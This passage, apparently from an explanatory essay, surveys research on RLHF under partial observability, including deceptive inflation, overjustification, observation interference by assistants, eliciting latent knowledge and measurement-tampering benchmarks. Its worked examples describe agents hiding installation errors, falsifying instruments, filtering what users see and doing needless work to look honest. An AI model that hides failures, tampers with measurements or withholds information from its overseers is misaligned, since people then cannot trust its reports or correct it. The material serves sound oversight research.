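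Here β sets how reliably the human picks the better history. With β = 1 and a difference in return of 1, the human picks the better history 73% of the time. An algorithm that knows these probabilities can calculate the difference in return between any two histories, so it learns G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

Lang and colleagues change what the human sees. A history *s* now produces observations O(*s*), and the human forms a belief B(*s*′ | O(*s*)), a probability for each history *s*′ that might have happened. The human then prefers whichever attempt has the higher *expected* return under this belief. The algorithm still uses the formula above, as if the human had seen everything, so what it learns is the *observation return*:

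$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

The observation return of a history is how good it looks, on average, to someone who sees only part of it. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π and J<sub>obs</sub>(π) its average observation return. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policies that maximise J<sub>obs</sub>, not J. The proof requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the human, although different states may look alike. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the algorithm only estimates the wrong function more precisely. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on people's choices without fitting a separate reward function.

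The human in this model is honest and applies a belief consistently. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less consistent, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The problem arises because the belief stays fixed while training changes the policy. If the human knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J<sub>obs</sub> would equal J. For example, an evaluator who knew that a robot always covered its camera would give it no credit for a picture of a delivered parcel.

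Without that knowledge, even a suspicious evaluator may reward tampering more than working. In the earlier invented example, an agent that works succeeds with probability 0.7, while an agent that falsifies the instruments always produces good readings. Suppose an evaluator who sees good readings believes with probability *b* that the task succeeded. The observation return is then 0.7*b* for working and *b* for tampering. Greater suspicion lowers both returns in proportion, so tampering scores higher unless *b* is zero.

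Lang and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that the human sometimes cannot solve the problem by choosing differently. Whether the human favours good readings or bad ones, training selects an action that always produces the favoured kind. Honest work produces a mixture of the two, so neither preference leads to it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the human's impression of a history is from the truth with two quantities, the *overestimation error* E<sup>+</sup> and the *underestimation error* E<sup>−</sup>:

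$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big) \qquad\quad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Averaging these over the histories that a policy produces gives Ē<sup>+</sup>(π) and Ē<sup>−</sup>(π). Two kinds of bad behaviour are then defined by comparison with a reference policy:

| Behaviour | Change in error | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | The human overestimates the policy more (Ē<sup>+</sup> rises) | The policy looks better (J<sub>obs</sub> rises) |
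| Overjustification | The human underestimates the policy less (Ē<sup>−</sup> falls) | The policy is really worse (J falls) |

Overjustification can involve giving the human accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting telling a supervisor about last week's work. The student could explain the work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Taking the full hour gives the supervisor a more accurate picture of the work, but leaves no time to decide what to do next.

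Neither definition mentions intention, so an agent can inflate its performance in this sense without knowing that a human is watching. This can happen because training has favoured the actions that looked good. The incentive to inflate performance comes from maximising the human's approval, whereas an assistant that shares the human's goals would need some other reason to withhold information.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, again assumes deterministic observations. Let π* be a policy that maximises the true return but not the observation return, and let π<sub>obs</sub> be one that maximises the observation return but not the true return. Then π<sub>obs</sub> must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

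The proof starts from the fact that E<sup>+</sup> − E<sup>−</sup> equals G<sub>obs</sub> − G for every history. Averaging gives Ē<sup>+</sup> − Ē<sup>−</sup> = J<sub>obs</sub> − J for every policy. Compared with π*, the policy π<sub>obs</sub> has a higher J<sub>obs</sub> and a lower J, so the difference between them is larger. It follows that

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]>0$$

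At least one of the brackets must be positive. If the first is positive, the human overestimates π<sub>obs</sub> more than π*. Since π<sub>obs</sub> also looks better to the human, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the human underestimates π<sub>obs</sub> less than π*. Since π<sub>obs</sub> also has a lower true return than π*, this is overjustification.

The theorem classifies failures but does not predict how often they occur or how severe they are. It does not apply when the policy that looks best is also the best. A misleading appearance also does not always mean a bad choice. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the human overrates the best action, and others in which training selects an inferior action that the human underrates. In another example, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state that the agent did not cause, and the trained policy gives up later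 reward to conceal it.

### When hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues apply the theory to an agent that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The human sees only the log. Installing the driver gives a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction to its command that discards any error messages. Hiding a failure this way brings a further penalty *r*, because the human dislikes it.

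A successful installation produces the same log with or without this instruction. A hidden failure produces a log that mentions only the driver, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Let *p*<sub>H</sub> be the probability that the human, on seeing such a log, assigns to a hidden failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time and *r* = 1, the returns are:

| Plan | True return | Observation return, *p*<sub>H</sub> = 0.5 | Observation return, *p*<sub>H</sub> = 0.9 |
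|---|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The best plan is to try CUDA and log any error. An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure will still train the agent to hide errors, and will overestimate the agent's return by 1.5 on average. If the evaluator puts that chance at 90%, training selects the honest plan of logging errors.

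To find the threshold, we only need to consider failed installations, because the last two plans look the same when CUDA installs correctly. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A log that mentions only the driver looks worth 1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>(5 + *r*). Hiding therefore pays when

$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With *r* = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. If the human disliked hidden failures much more, with *r* = 5, hiding would stop increasing the reward at 50% suspicion. The chance of a successful installation does not affect this threshold.

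The best plan depends on how likely CUDA is to install. If it installs only one time in ten, the agent should install the driver and stop, for a true return of 1. But an evaluator who sees the resulting log and thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA without hiding errors looks worth −2.5, which is its true return. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything. A less suspicious evaluator would train the agent to hide errors instead. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads to the best policy, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping.

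### When verbose logging pays

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the default log omits successes rather than errors, so it looks the same whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or stops after Python. The agent can also choose verbose logging, which records success but produces long output that the human would rather not read.

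Count returns from the point at which Python is installed. NumPy is worth 5 if it installs and −1 if it fails, and the verbose output costs 1 if the installation succeeds. Let *p*<sub>D</sub> be the probability that a human who sees no message about NumPy assigns to a quiet success. With a 50% chance of success:

| Plan | True return | Observation return, *p*<sub>D</sub> = 0.1 | Observation return, *p*<sub>D</sub> = 0.9 |
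|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Try NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Try NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Stopping looks worth 5*p*<sub>D</sub> and verbose logging is worth 1.5, so training favors verbose logging over stopping when *p*<sub>D</sub> is below 0.3. A distrustful human therefore trains the agent to supply proof that isn't worth producing, while a trusting one trains it to do nothing, because a silent log already looks like success. Default logging is the best plan, but training never selects it, because an agent that stops always leaves the promising log, while one that tries to install NumPy risks a visible failure.

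Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by fitting reward functions to a simulated human's choices and computing the best policy for each. The CUDA results matched the predicted threshold exactly, and the NumPy results matched in all but four of the settings tested. Because the human was simulated, this confirms the calculations but does not show how people form beliefs. Other experiments, however, have found that feedback training can mislead real people.

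### When two histories look the same

The failures above arise partly because the algorithm assumes that the human saw everything. Suppose instead that it has an exact model of what the human saw and believed. It can then treat the human's choice as based on what they believed happened instead of what actually happened. Lang and colleagues ask whether this is enough to recover the true return.

In the CUDA example, it is not. Installing CUDA successfully leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose that the human, on seeing this log, considers both histories equally likely. The human's choices then reveal only the average value of the two, and all the following reward functions fit the choices equally well:

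| Reward function | CUDA installed, errors logged | CUDA installed, errors hidden | Average | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 10 | 10 | Log any error |
| Alternative 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Log any error |
| Alternative 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Hide any error |

Under the second alternative, the expected return is 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for logging them. No amount of this kind of feedback can rule that function out. The values could also be −90 and 110, so a compatible function could favour hiding by any margin.

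In general, a return function G̃ is compatible with the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c, \qquad \text{where}\quad \sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0 \ \text{ for every observation sequence } o$$

Here *c* is a constant, and G′ must be a return function that adds up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. In the second alternative, G′ is −10 for the history with logged errors, +10 for the one with hidden errors, and 0 for all others. If G′ can only be zero everywhere, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

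Even when two histories look the same to the human, the algorithm can sometimes work out the return for each. In the NumPy example, the human cannot distinguish a quiet success from stopping after Python. But the algorithm can compare an immediate failure with stopping immediately to find how much a failure lowers the return. It can then add that amount back to the return for installing Python and visibly failing, which gives the return for stopping after Python. Since the algorithm is also given the human's belief, it can use the rating of the log that the two histories share to work out the return for a quiet success.

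Lang and colleagues used four versions of the two examples to compare ordinary RLHF with an algorithm that knew the simulated human's belief. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four, while the informed algorithm produced the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory still allowed harmful alternatives. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned return.

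Knowing the human's belief can even make matters worse. Suppose an agent has three options. Two look identical and are equally mediocre, and the third is visibly better. Ordinary RLHF selects the third. An algorithm that models the human's uncertainty about the other two might choose a return function that fits the human's feedback but gives one of them an enormous value. The algorithm therefore also needs a safe way to choose among the return functions that fit the feedback, which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

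### Beliefs about features

Specifying a probability for every possible history would be impractical, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. Each feature ω has a value R<sub>ω</sub> to the human. The true return depends on how strongly each feature is present in a history ξ, written λ<sub>ω</sub>(ξ). The human's rating depends on how strongly the feature *seems* to be present in the observation *o*, written ε<sub>ω</sub>(*o*):

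$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

A *human belief model* specifies the features, their true and believed strengths, and any limits on the values the human might give them. An algorithm with this model can infer those values from the human's ratings, then apply them to the features' true strengths.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns an evaluator who misses a vulnerability in a block of code. If the evaluator never recognises a vulnerability in any block, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. A return function that rewards them would fit the feedback perfectly. Now add a second block, in which the evaluator does notice the vulnerability. Suppose that valid code is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5:

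| Block | True features | Believed features | Human's rating | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability missed | Valid, vulnerable | Valid | 2 | −3 |
| Vulnerability noticed | Valid, vulnerable | Valid, vulnerable | −3 | −3 |

The difference between the human's ratings gives the value of a vulnerability, −5. The algorithm can then correct the first rating, even though the human never discovers the mistake. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if some weighted combination of the believed features can reproduce the true features of every history. People must recognise each kind of problem at least sometimes, but they don't have to detect every instance. Likewise, if evaluators never recognise a falsified measurement, the algorithm cannot learn from their ratings how much they would object to it.

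The algorithm does not need the human's exact belief model either. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute is enough if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and *covers* the human's model, meaning that it can represent every combination of true return and human rating that the real model allows.

They propose building a substitute from large neural networks. One network receives the complete history, and its internal activity stands in for the true features. A second receives only what the human saw, and its internal activity stands in for the human's beliefs. The designer trains a linear function to predict the human's ratings from the second network's activity, then applies that function to the first network's activity to score complete histories.

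The second network has to miss what the human would miss. If the human only lacks information, the designer can use the same network for both roles and hide the missing information from it. If the human can't understand what is visible, the designer might prompt the network to imitate a typical evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they did not test it. A network prompted to imitate an evaluator may still represent the vulnerability internally, in which case the linear function would learn that people like vulnerable code.

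### Which measurement tampering does the model include?

Lang and colleagues assume that the human's observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions. The agent can therefore affect what the human sees only by changing the state. In the CUDA example, failing with hidden errors and failing with logged errors are different states, and each produces its own log.

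| What the agent does | Does the model include it? |
|---|---|
| Covers the guard's camera or edits a log file | Yes, if the state includes the camera's condition or the file's contents |
| Falsifies several instruments together | Yes, because one observation can contain several readings |
| Tells the evaluator that the parcel arrived | No, if the message is only an action |
| Persuades the evaluator to interpret the same readings differently | No, because the rule that turns observations into beliefs is fixed |
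| Changes the stored record of the evaluator's choices | No; this is reward function tampering, by way of the feedback |

Lang and colleagues leave out of their analysis cases where an agent reports directly on its own work, such as an agent that manages someone's money and assures them that their assets are growing when they are not. This omission matters because a user may know little about an agent's work beyond what the agent writes.

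A modeller could add reports back to the model by treating the latest message as part of the state. The proof of Theorem 4.5 would still work, because it only compares each history's true return with its observation return. The modeller would then need to specify what the human believes after reading the agent's claims, including how much the human trusts them. Lang and Forré allow observations to depend on the whole history, including actions, so their framework can include reports without this change. But their results concern what an algorithm can infer from people's ratings, not how an agent trained on those ratings will behave.

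## Would an assistant that shares the human's goals ever withhold information?

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant that shares the human's goals can sometimes have reason to withhold information. It may do so to pass on something only it knows, to learn what the human wants, or to help a human who makes mistakes. Such an assistant gains nothing from a flattering impression, unlike an agent trained on people's ratings, which may hide its errors to get better ratings.

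### One payoff and two views of the world

An *assistance game* has two players, a human and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, so the assistant has to learn what she values from what she does. Earlier analyses assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. In the *partially observable* version, each player receives separate observations, with probabilities that depend on the new state *s*′ and on both players' latest actions:

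$$O\big(o^{H},\,o^{A}\mid s',\,a^{H},\,a^{A}\big)$$

The assistant can therefore change what the human sees without changing anything else in the world.

A pair of policies is *optimal* if no other pair gives a higher expected total reward. In an optimal pair, each player's policy is also a *best response*, meaning it does as well as possible given the other's. Finding such a pair is extremely hard in general. For a simpler game in which only the human has private information, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that guarantee roughly 63% of the best pair's reward in the long run. The theorems below describe ideal players, whose policies a practical algorithm may not find.

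### Degraded signals

Emmons and colleagues define withholding by comparing signals. One signal is at most as informative as another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the state. If P and P̂ give the probabilities of each observation in state *s*, this requires a single random procedure F such that

$$\hat P(\hat o\mid s)=\sum_{o}F(\hat o\mid o)\,P(o\mid s)\qquad\text{for every state } s$$

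For example, suppose a falsified instrument always reads 1. Anyone with an accurate instrument can reproduce that output by ignoring the true reading and writing 1, but nobody can recover the true reading from the falsified one, so the falsified signal is strictly less informative.

An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gave the human a strictly more informative signal. Requiring equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as when an assistant is too busy delivering a parcel to write a report. An agent that skips its work and falsifies the instruments interferes in this sense if it could have skipped the work without falsifying the instruments.

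### Why the assistant turns the logs on

In the simplest example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. Logging is off, but the assistant can turn it on without penalty. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't.

Without a log, running the experiment has an average payoff of −0.5, so the human does nothing and both players receive 0. With a log, she runs the experiment only after a success, for an average payoff of 0.5. The optimal assistant turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. An agent trained on ratings might hide them.

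Emmons and colleagues generalise this to any game in which the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human can work out everything it has observed. Such a game always has an optimal pair in which the assistant never takes an interfering action. If an optimal pair includes interfering actions, replacing each one with the more informative alternative gives another optimal pair. The reward stays the same because the human can apply F to the better signal herself and then act as she did before.

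### Filtering a list to pass on what the assistant knows

This argument holds only if the human can reproduce the degraded signal, which she can't do if the assistant's choice of what to hide depends on something she hasn't seen.

Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which versions are compatible but can't tell her; it can only remove versions from the list. She then installs one, and both receive a reward of 1 if it is available and compatible, or 0 otherwise.

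If four versions are available and one is compatible, a human who sees the full list and picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, she always succeeds. Only one of the assistant's 1,024 actions hides nothing, and an assistant that always takes that action tells her nothing about compatibility. Every optimal pair in this game therefore includes interfering actions. The human can take the shortened list at face value, so she doesn't need a secret code to benefit from it.

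In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) found a similar effect in a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes. An algorithm chose which features of each home to show to a simulated reader, who then estimated the price and the remaining features. Ten well-chosen features led to better estimates than all 43. The algorithm had access to the price but couldn't show it, so it could use the price to pick features that would lead the reader close to the right answer.

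### One action or a whole policy

A more informative observation never lowers the best achievable reward for a single decision-maker who chooses optimally. The human does better with the filtered list than with the full one, but this doesn't contradict that classic result. The filtered list counts as less informative because the definition of an interfering action compares signals as if she knew nothing about how the assistant chooses what to remove. Under that assumption, the assistant could be removing versions at random, and a randomly shortened list is a degraded copy of the full one.

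Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have chosen its actions by another rule that has the same effect on the state and the reward but gives a strictly more informative signal to a human who *knows the rule*. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can work out from the filtered list which available versions will work. She no longer learns which incompatible versions were available, but she could not have learned about compatibility from the full list. Neither list is strictly more informative than the other, so the filter interferes at the level of actions but not at the level of policies.

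| Assistant's rule | Interfering actions? | Interfering policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Show every version | No | No |
| Remove the incompatible versions | Yes | No |
| Remove versions at random | Yes | Yes |

The policy definition also covers omissions. For example, an assistant may know that a door is locked and be able to show the human this by visibly trying the handle, without changing anything else. If it doesn't try the handle, it can be interfering.

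Every partially observable assistance game has at least one optimal pair of human and assistant policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. At each step, the proof selects, from the assistant policies that belong to an optimal pair, the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, measured by entropy. Any more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal, because the human could degrade its signal herself. But it would leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the selection.

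This theorem depends on the human being able to interpret the assistant's choices, and some optimal rules are hard to interpret. In an example from Guo and Spiess, one hidden number is 0 or 1 and a second is 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. An algorithm may reveal only one number, and it reveals the first if their sum is odd and the second otherwise. A reader who knows this rule can always work out both numbers, but one who ignores it and guesses that the missing number equals its average has an expected squared error of 10.25. That error would be 0.25 if the algorithm always revealed the second number.

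### Finding out what the human wants

An assistant without private information may still interfere if the human's ordinary choices don't reveal what it needs to know. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the human chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant later chooses one for her next job. She cares a little about whether a processor is made by AMD or Intel, and a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs). The assistant knows neither preference.

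Suppose both machines on offer today are CPU machines, one AMD and one Intel. Her choice will reveal only the preference that matters less. The assistant can alter the display so that one of them appears to be a GPU machine, and her choice then reveals the preference that matters more. The right processor today is worth 1, and the right type of machine later is worth 10. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the average rewards are:

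| What happens today | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display is accurate and she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The display is altered and she picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The display is accurate and she signals her GPU preference by a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The display is accurate, she picks her favourite and sends a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The third row shows why this case doesn't contradict the theorems. She could pick the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", whatever processors they contain. So an optimal pair without interference exists, but it requires her to ignore what she wants today and follow a code that both players somehow agreed on. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They prove that if she instead picks the best immediate option whenever her choice affects nothing else,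 some games have no optimal pair without interference, at either level.

For a single decision, the assistant could reasonably just ask the human. The question here concerns assistants that make so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden.

### Helping a human who makes mistakes

The remaining reason applies even if neither player knows anything the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues model an imperfect human as *Boltzmann-rational*, which extends the rule for human choices in RLHF from two options to any number of actions *a*:

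$$P(a)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid a]\big)$$

As before, a higher β makes her choices more reliable. Her beliefs are accurate, but she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

Suppose she is about to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which flag is better. After reading the summary, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7. With β = 1:

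| What she reads | Value she gives the better flag | Chance she picks it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |
| Manual, average of both cases | | | 3.862 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The summary is a degraded copy of the manual, but it leads to more reward. The manual makes her careless when it shows that the difference is small, and it can hardly help when the difference is large, because she almost always chooses correctly then anyway.

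The summary's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that people err more when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues say that a manual is more complicated and so easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include its length. The summary is better only when β is above about 0.77; at β = 0.5, the manual yields 3.71 and the summary 3.52. For a human whose choices are close enough to random, extra information never makes things worse on average. For a very accurate human, withholding helps if the extra detail shows only *how much* better the best option is, but she should have any detail that might change which option is best.

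This kind of interference also occurs at the policy level. That is consistent with the theorem about optimal pairs, because a human who makes mistakes isn't playing optimally.

Economists have reached a related result with a different model of human limits. In *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), a well-intentioned adviser informs a reader for whom information takes effort to process. Full disclosure is always best when there is a single issue to consider, but with several, the adviser may withhold some information so that the reader pays attention to the rest.

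### What a communication channel changes

If the assistant can send the human everything it has observed, it no longer has to filter the list of versions, because it can name the compatible ones. If the human can message the assistant, it no longer has to alter the display to learn her preference. Emmons and colleagues prove that with unlimited communication in both directions, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the human takes her observations at face value and the assistant doesn't interfere at either level.

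| Reason to interfere | Assistant can message the human | Human can message the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on private information | Removed | Remains |
| To learn her preferences | Remains | Removed |
| To help her avoid mistakes | Remains | Remains |

Messages don't help in the manual example because neither player has anything to tell the other. In practice, messages also take time to read, and one player may misunderstand the other.

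An assistant that shares the human's goals may still withhold information if sharing it wouldn't change the human's decision. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that its next move will topple a stack of goods. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe move is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects 49 on average and would approve the move. If the robot asks for her decision and she doesn't take the question as a warning, she will still approve it. Asking also lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even though it knows the move is harmful. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would respond to the question by stopping the move.

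In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model an assistant that can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a human who can switch it off. In one example, the assistant knows which operating system a file-deleting program was written for, and the human knows which one she has. If the assistant always waits for her decision, the average reward is 1. The optimal assistant waits only when the program was written for the newer system and runs it immediately otherwise, which raises the average to 1.75. They prove that better communication never lowers the best achievable reward, but a limited channel can lead an optimal assistant to wait for the human less often.

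### Hidden information as evidence of bad aims

A user who discovers that an assistant removed six versions from a list can't conclude from this alone that it has bad aims. An assistant covering up a failure might remove the same six as one steering her away from broken software. To tell them apart, she needs to know what the assistant knew and how that knowledge affected its choice. In deceptive inflation, by contrast, the human overestimates how well the agent has done.

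Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can keep *calibrated* beliefs, meaning that things she thinks are 70% likely are true 70% of the time. If the policy changes between rounds, she also needs to know how it changes. If she is unsure of the policy, calibrated probabilities for the possible policies are enough. In the example with the two computers, even if she knew that the assistant sometimes invents a GPU machine, she would still choose by her GPU preference because the one on her screen might be real.

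Calibrated beliefs can still be uninformative. If the assistant in the logging example never turns logging on, the human correctly believes that there is a 50% chance that CUDA is installed, but she loses the 0.5 she would have gained from the log. *The Confidence Game* (2026) finds the same limit for agents that misreport their confidence for their own benefit. A user who knows how such an agent reports can avoid exploitation, but can't recover information that the reports have destroyed.

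The incentives here all arise from helping the human, so they don't show what an agent that maximises approval would hide. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants that share the human's goals should make it clear when they have withheld something and let users override that choice.

### How much should the assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information both helps and harms. The human chooses one of five products. Each has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the product's value is their sum. She sees only the first attribute, while the assistant sees the second attribute of some products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, which she never chooses. She picks among the others by the Boltzmann rule, using the attribute she sees.

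The assistant's best choice is to hide the products with the lowest second attributes, counting any it can't see as 0.5. This steers her away from products it knows to be poor, but may remove one that she rightly likes. If the assistant sees two of the second attributes, the rules of the game give these average rewards at the two extremes of human accuracy:

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the best she can see |
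|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The simulations varied β from 0.01 to 100, with 30,000 trials for each setting, and the results match this pattern. With an almost random human, the assistant should hide four products and in effect make the choice itself, even though it knows less than she does. As she becomes more accurate, hiding many products does more harm than good.

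A second test varied how many of the five second attributes the assistant could see, from none to all. When it could see none, hiding each additional product lowered the reward, as the theorem about private information suggests. As the assistant could see more, the best number of products to hide rose, up to a limit.

The simulated human never considers why a product is missing, and the assistant has to hide the same number of products every time, even when all the products it can see are good. Emmons and colleagues tested only this game and used no human subjects, and they suggest studying other games and human subjects in future work.

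## Can a model's own knowledge reveal that measurements were tampered with?

An evaluator who sees only the readings may reward a falsified success. The model that planned the falsification had to predict what the instruments would show, which may have required it to represent what was really happening. If engineers could read this representation, the evaluator would not have to rely on the readings alone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem of extracting such knowledge in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, usually shortened to ELK.

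### A predictor and a reporter

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to a good one. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a copy or feed the camera a false picture, and its forecast video would look perfect.

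The predictor would almost certainly have to take the tampering into account to forecast the false picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The designers train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope it stays accurate in complicated ones.

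Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In simple situations the two always agree, so the training data can't favour the translator. The data may even favour the simulator, because if a labeller makes a mistake, only the simulator reproduces it. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in the vault, the translator answers that it is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

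Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that has even one plausible counterexample. The problem was unsolved by that standard when they invited outside proposals. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports that its researchers knew of a counterexample to every training strategy they had thought of. A simple strategy might still work on the models people actually build.

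### Why more instruments may not help

The obvious alternative is to install more cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may fail against a sufficiently capable AI. They would also rather not have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that guards it.

A small calculation shows how little agreement can be worth. Suppose each of *n* instruments always gives a good reading after a success, and gives one by mistake after 10% of failures, independently of the others. Suppose also that when the task fails, the agent falsifies every instrument with probability *t*. Then unanimous good readings are more likely after a success than after a failure by the factor

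$$\frac{P(\text{all good}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{all good}\mid\text{failure})}=\frac{1}{t+(1-t)\,0.1^{\,n}}$$

| Instruments | Factor with no tampering | Factor if the agent tampers after 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10.0 |

Each new instrument multiplies the strength of the evidence by ten when there is no tampering, but with tampering the combined strength can never exceed 1/*t*, however many instruments there are. An agent that searches for plans with good readings will push *t* towards 1, at which point agreement between the instruments provides no evidence to the evaluator.

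Disagreement between instruments is more useful. If the agent has to tamper with three instruments separately and succeeds with each one 80% of the time, some readings will look good and others bad in 48% of cases. With ten instruments, that rises to 89%. Extra instruments therefore help mainly by exposing botched tampering, and they stop helping if the agent never botches it or finds one action that falsifies every reading.

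### The first benchmark

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, ran the first experiments on using a model's internal activity this way. Each example in their datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. Every measurement matches the truth in the *trusted set*, which contains simple cases, but may not in the larger and harder *untrusted set*. A *real positive* is an untrusted example in which all the measurements are good and the desired outcome occurred. A *fake positive* is one in which all the measurements are good but the outcome did not occur. A detection method has to tell these apart without seeing the true answers for the untrusted set.

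This split imitates a plausible way of training a model. At first the model copies people, who understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering. Later, reinforcement learning leads it to take actions that people can no longer understand.

The simplest dataset represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. A vault is a list that starts with one diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" run some code, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. A diamond's shine and hardness are both 5.

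| | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds a piece of shiny glass at the end of the list | Makes the shine function always return 5, puts a hard rock at the front of the list, and makes the description always mention a diamond |
| Robber | Removes the last item, which is the glass | Removes the last item, which is the diamond |
| Left in the vault | The diamond | The rock |
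| Shine, hardness, description | 5, 5, diamond | 5, 5, diamond |

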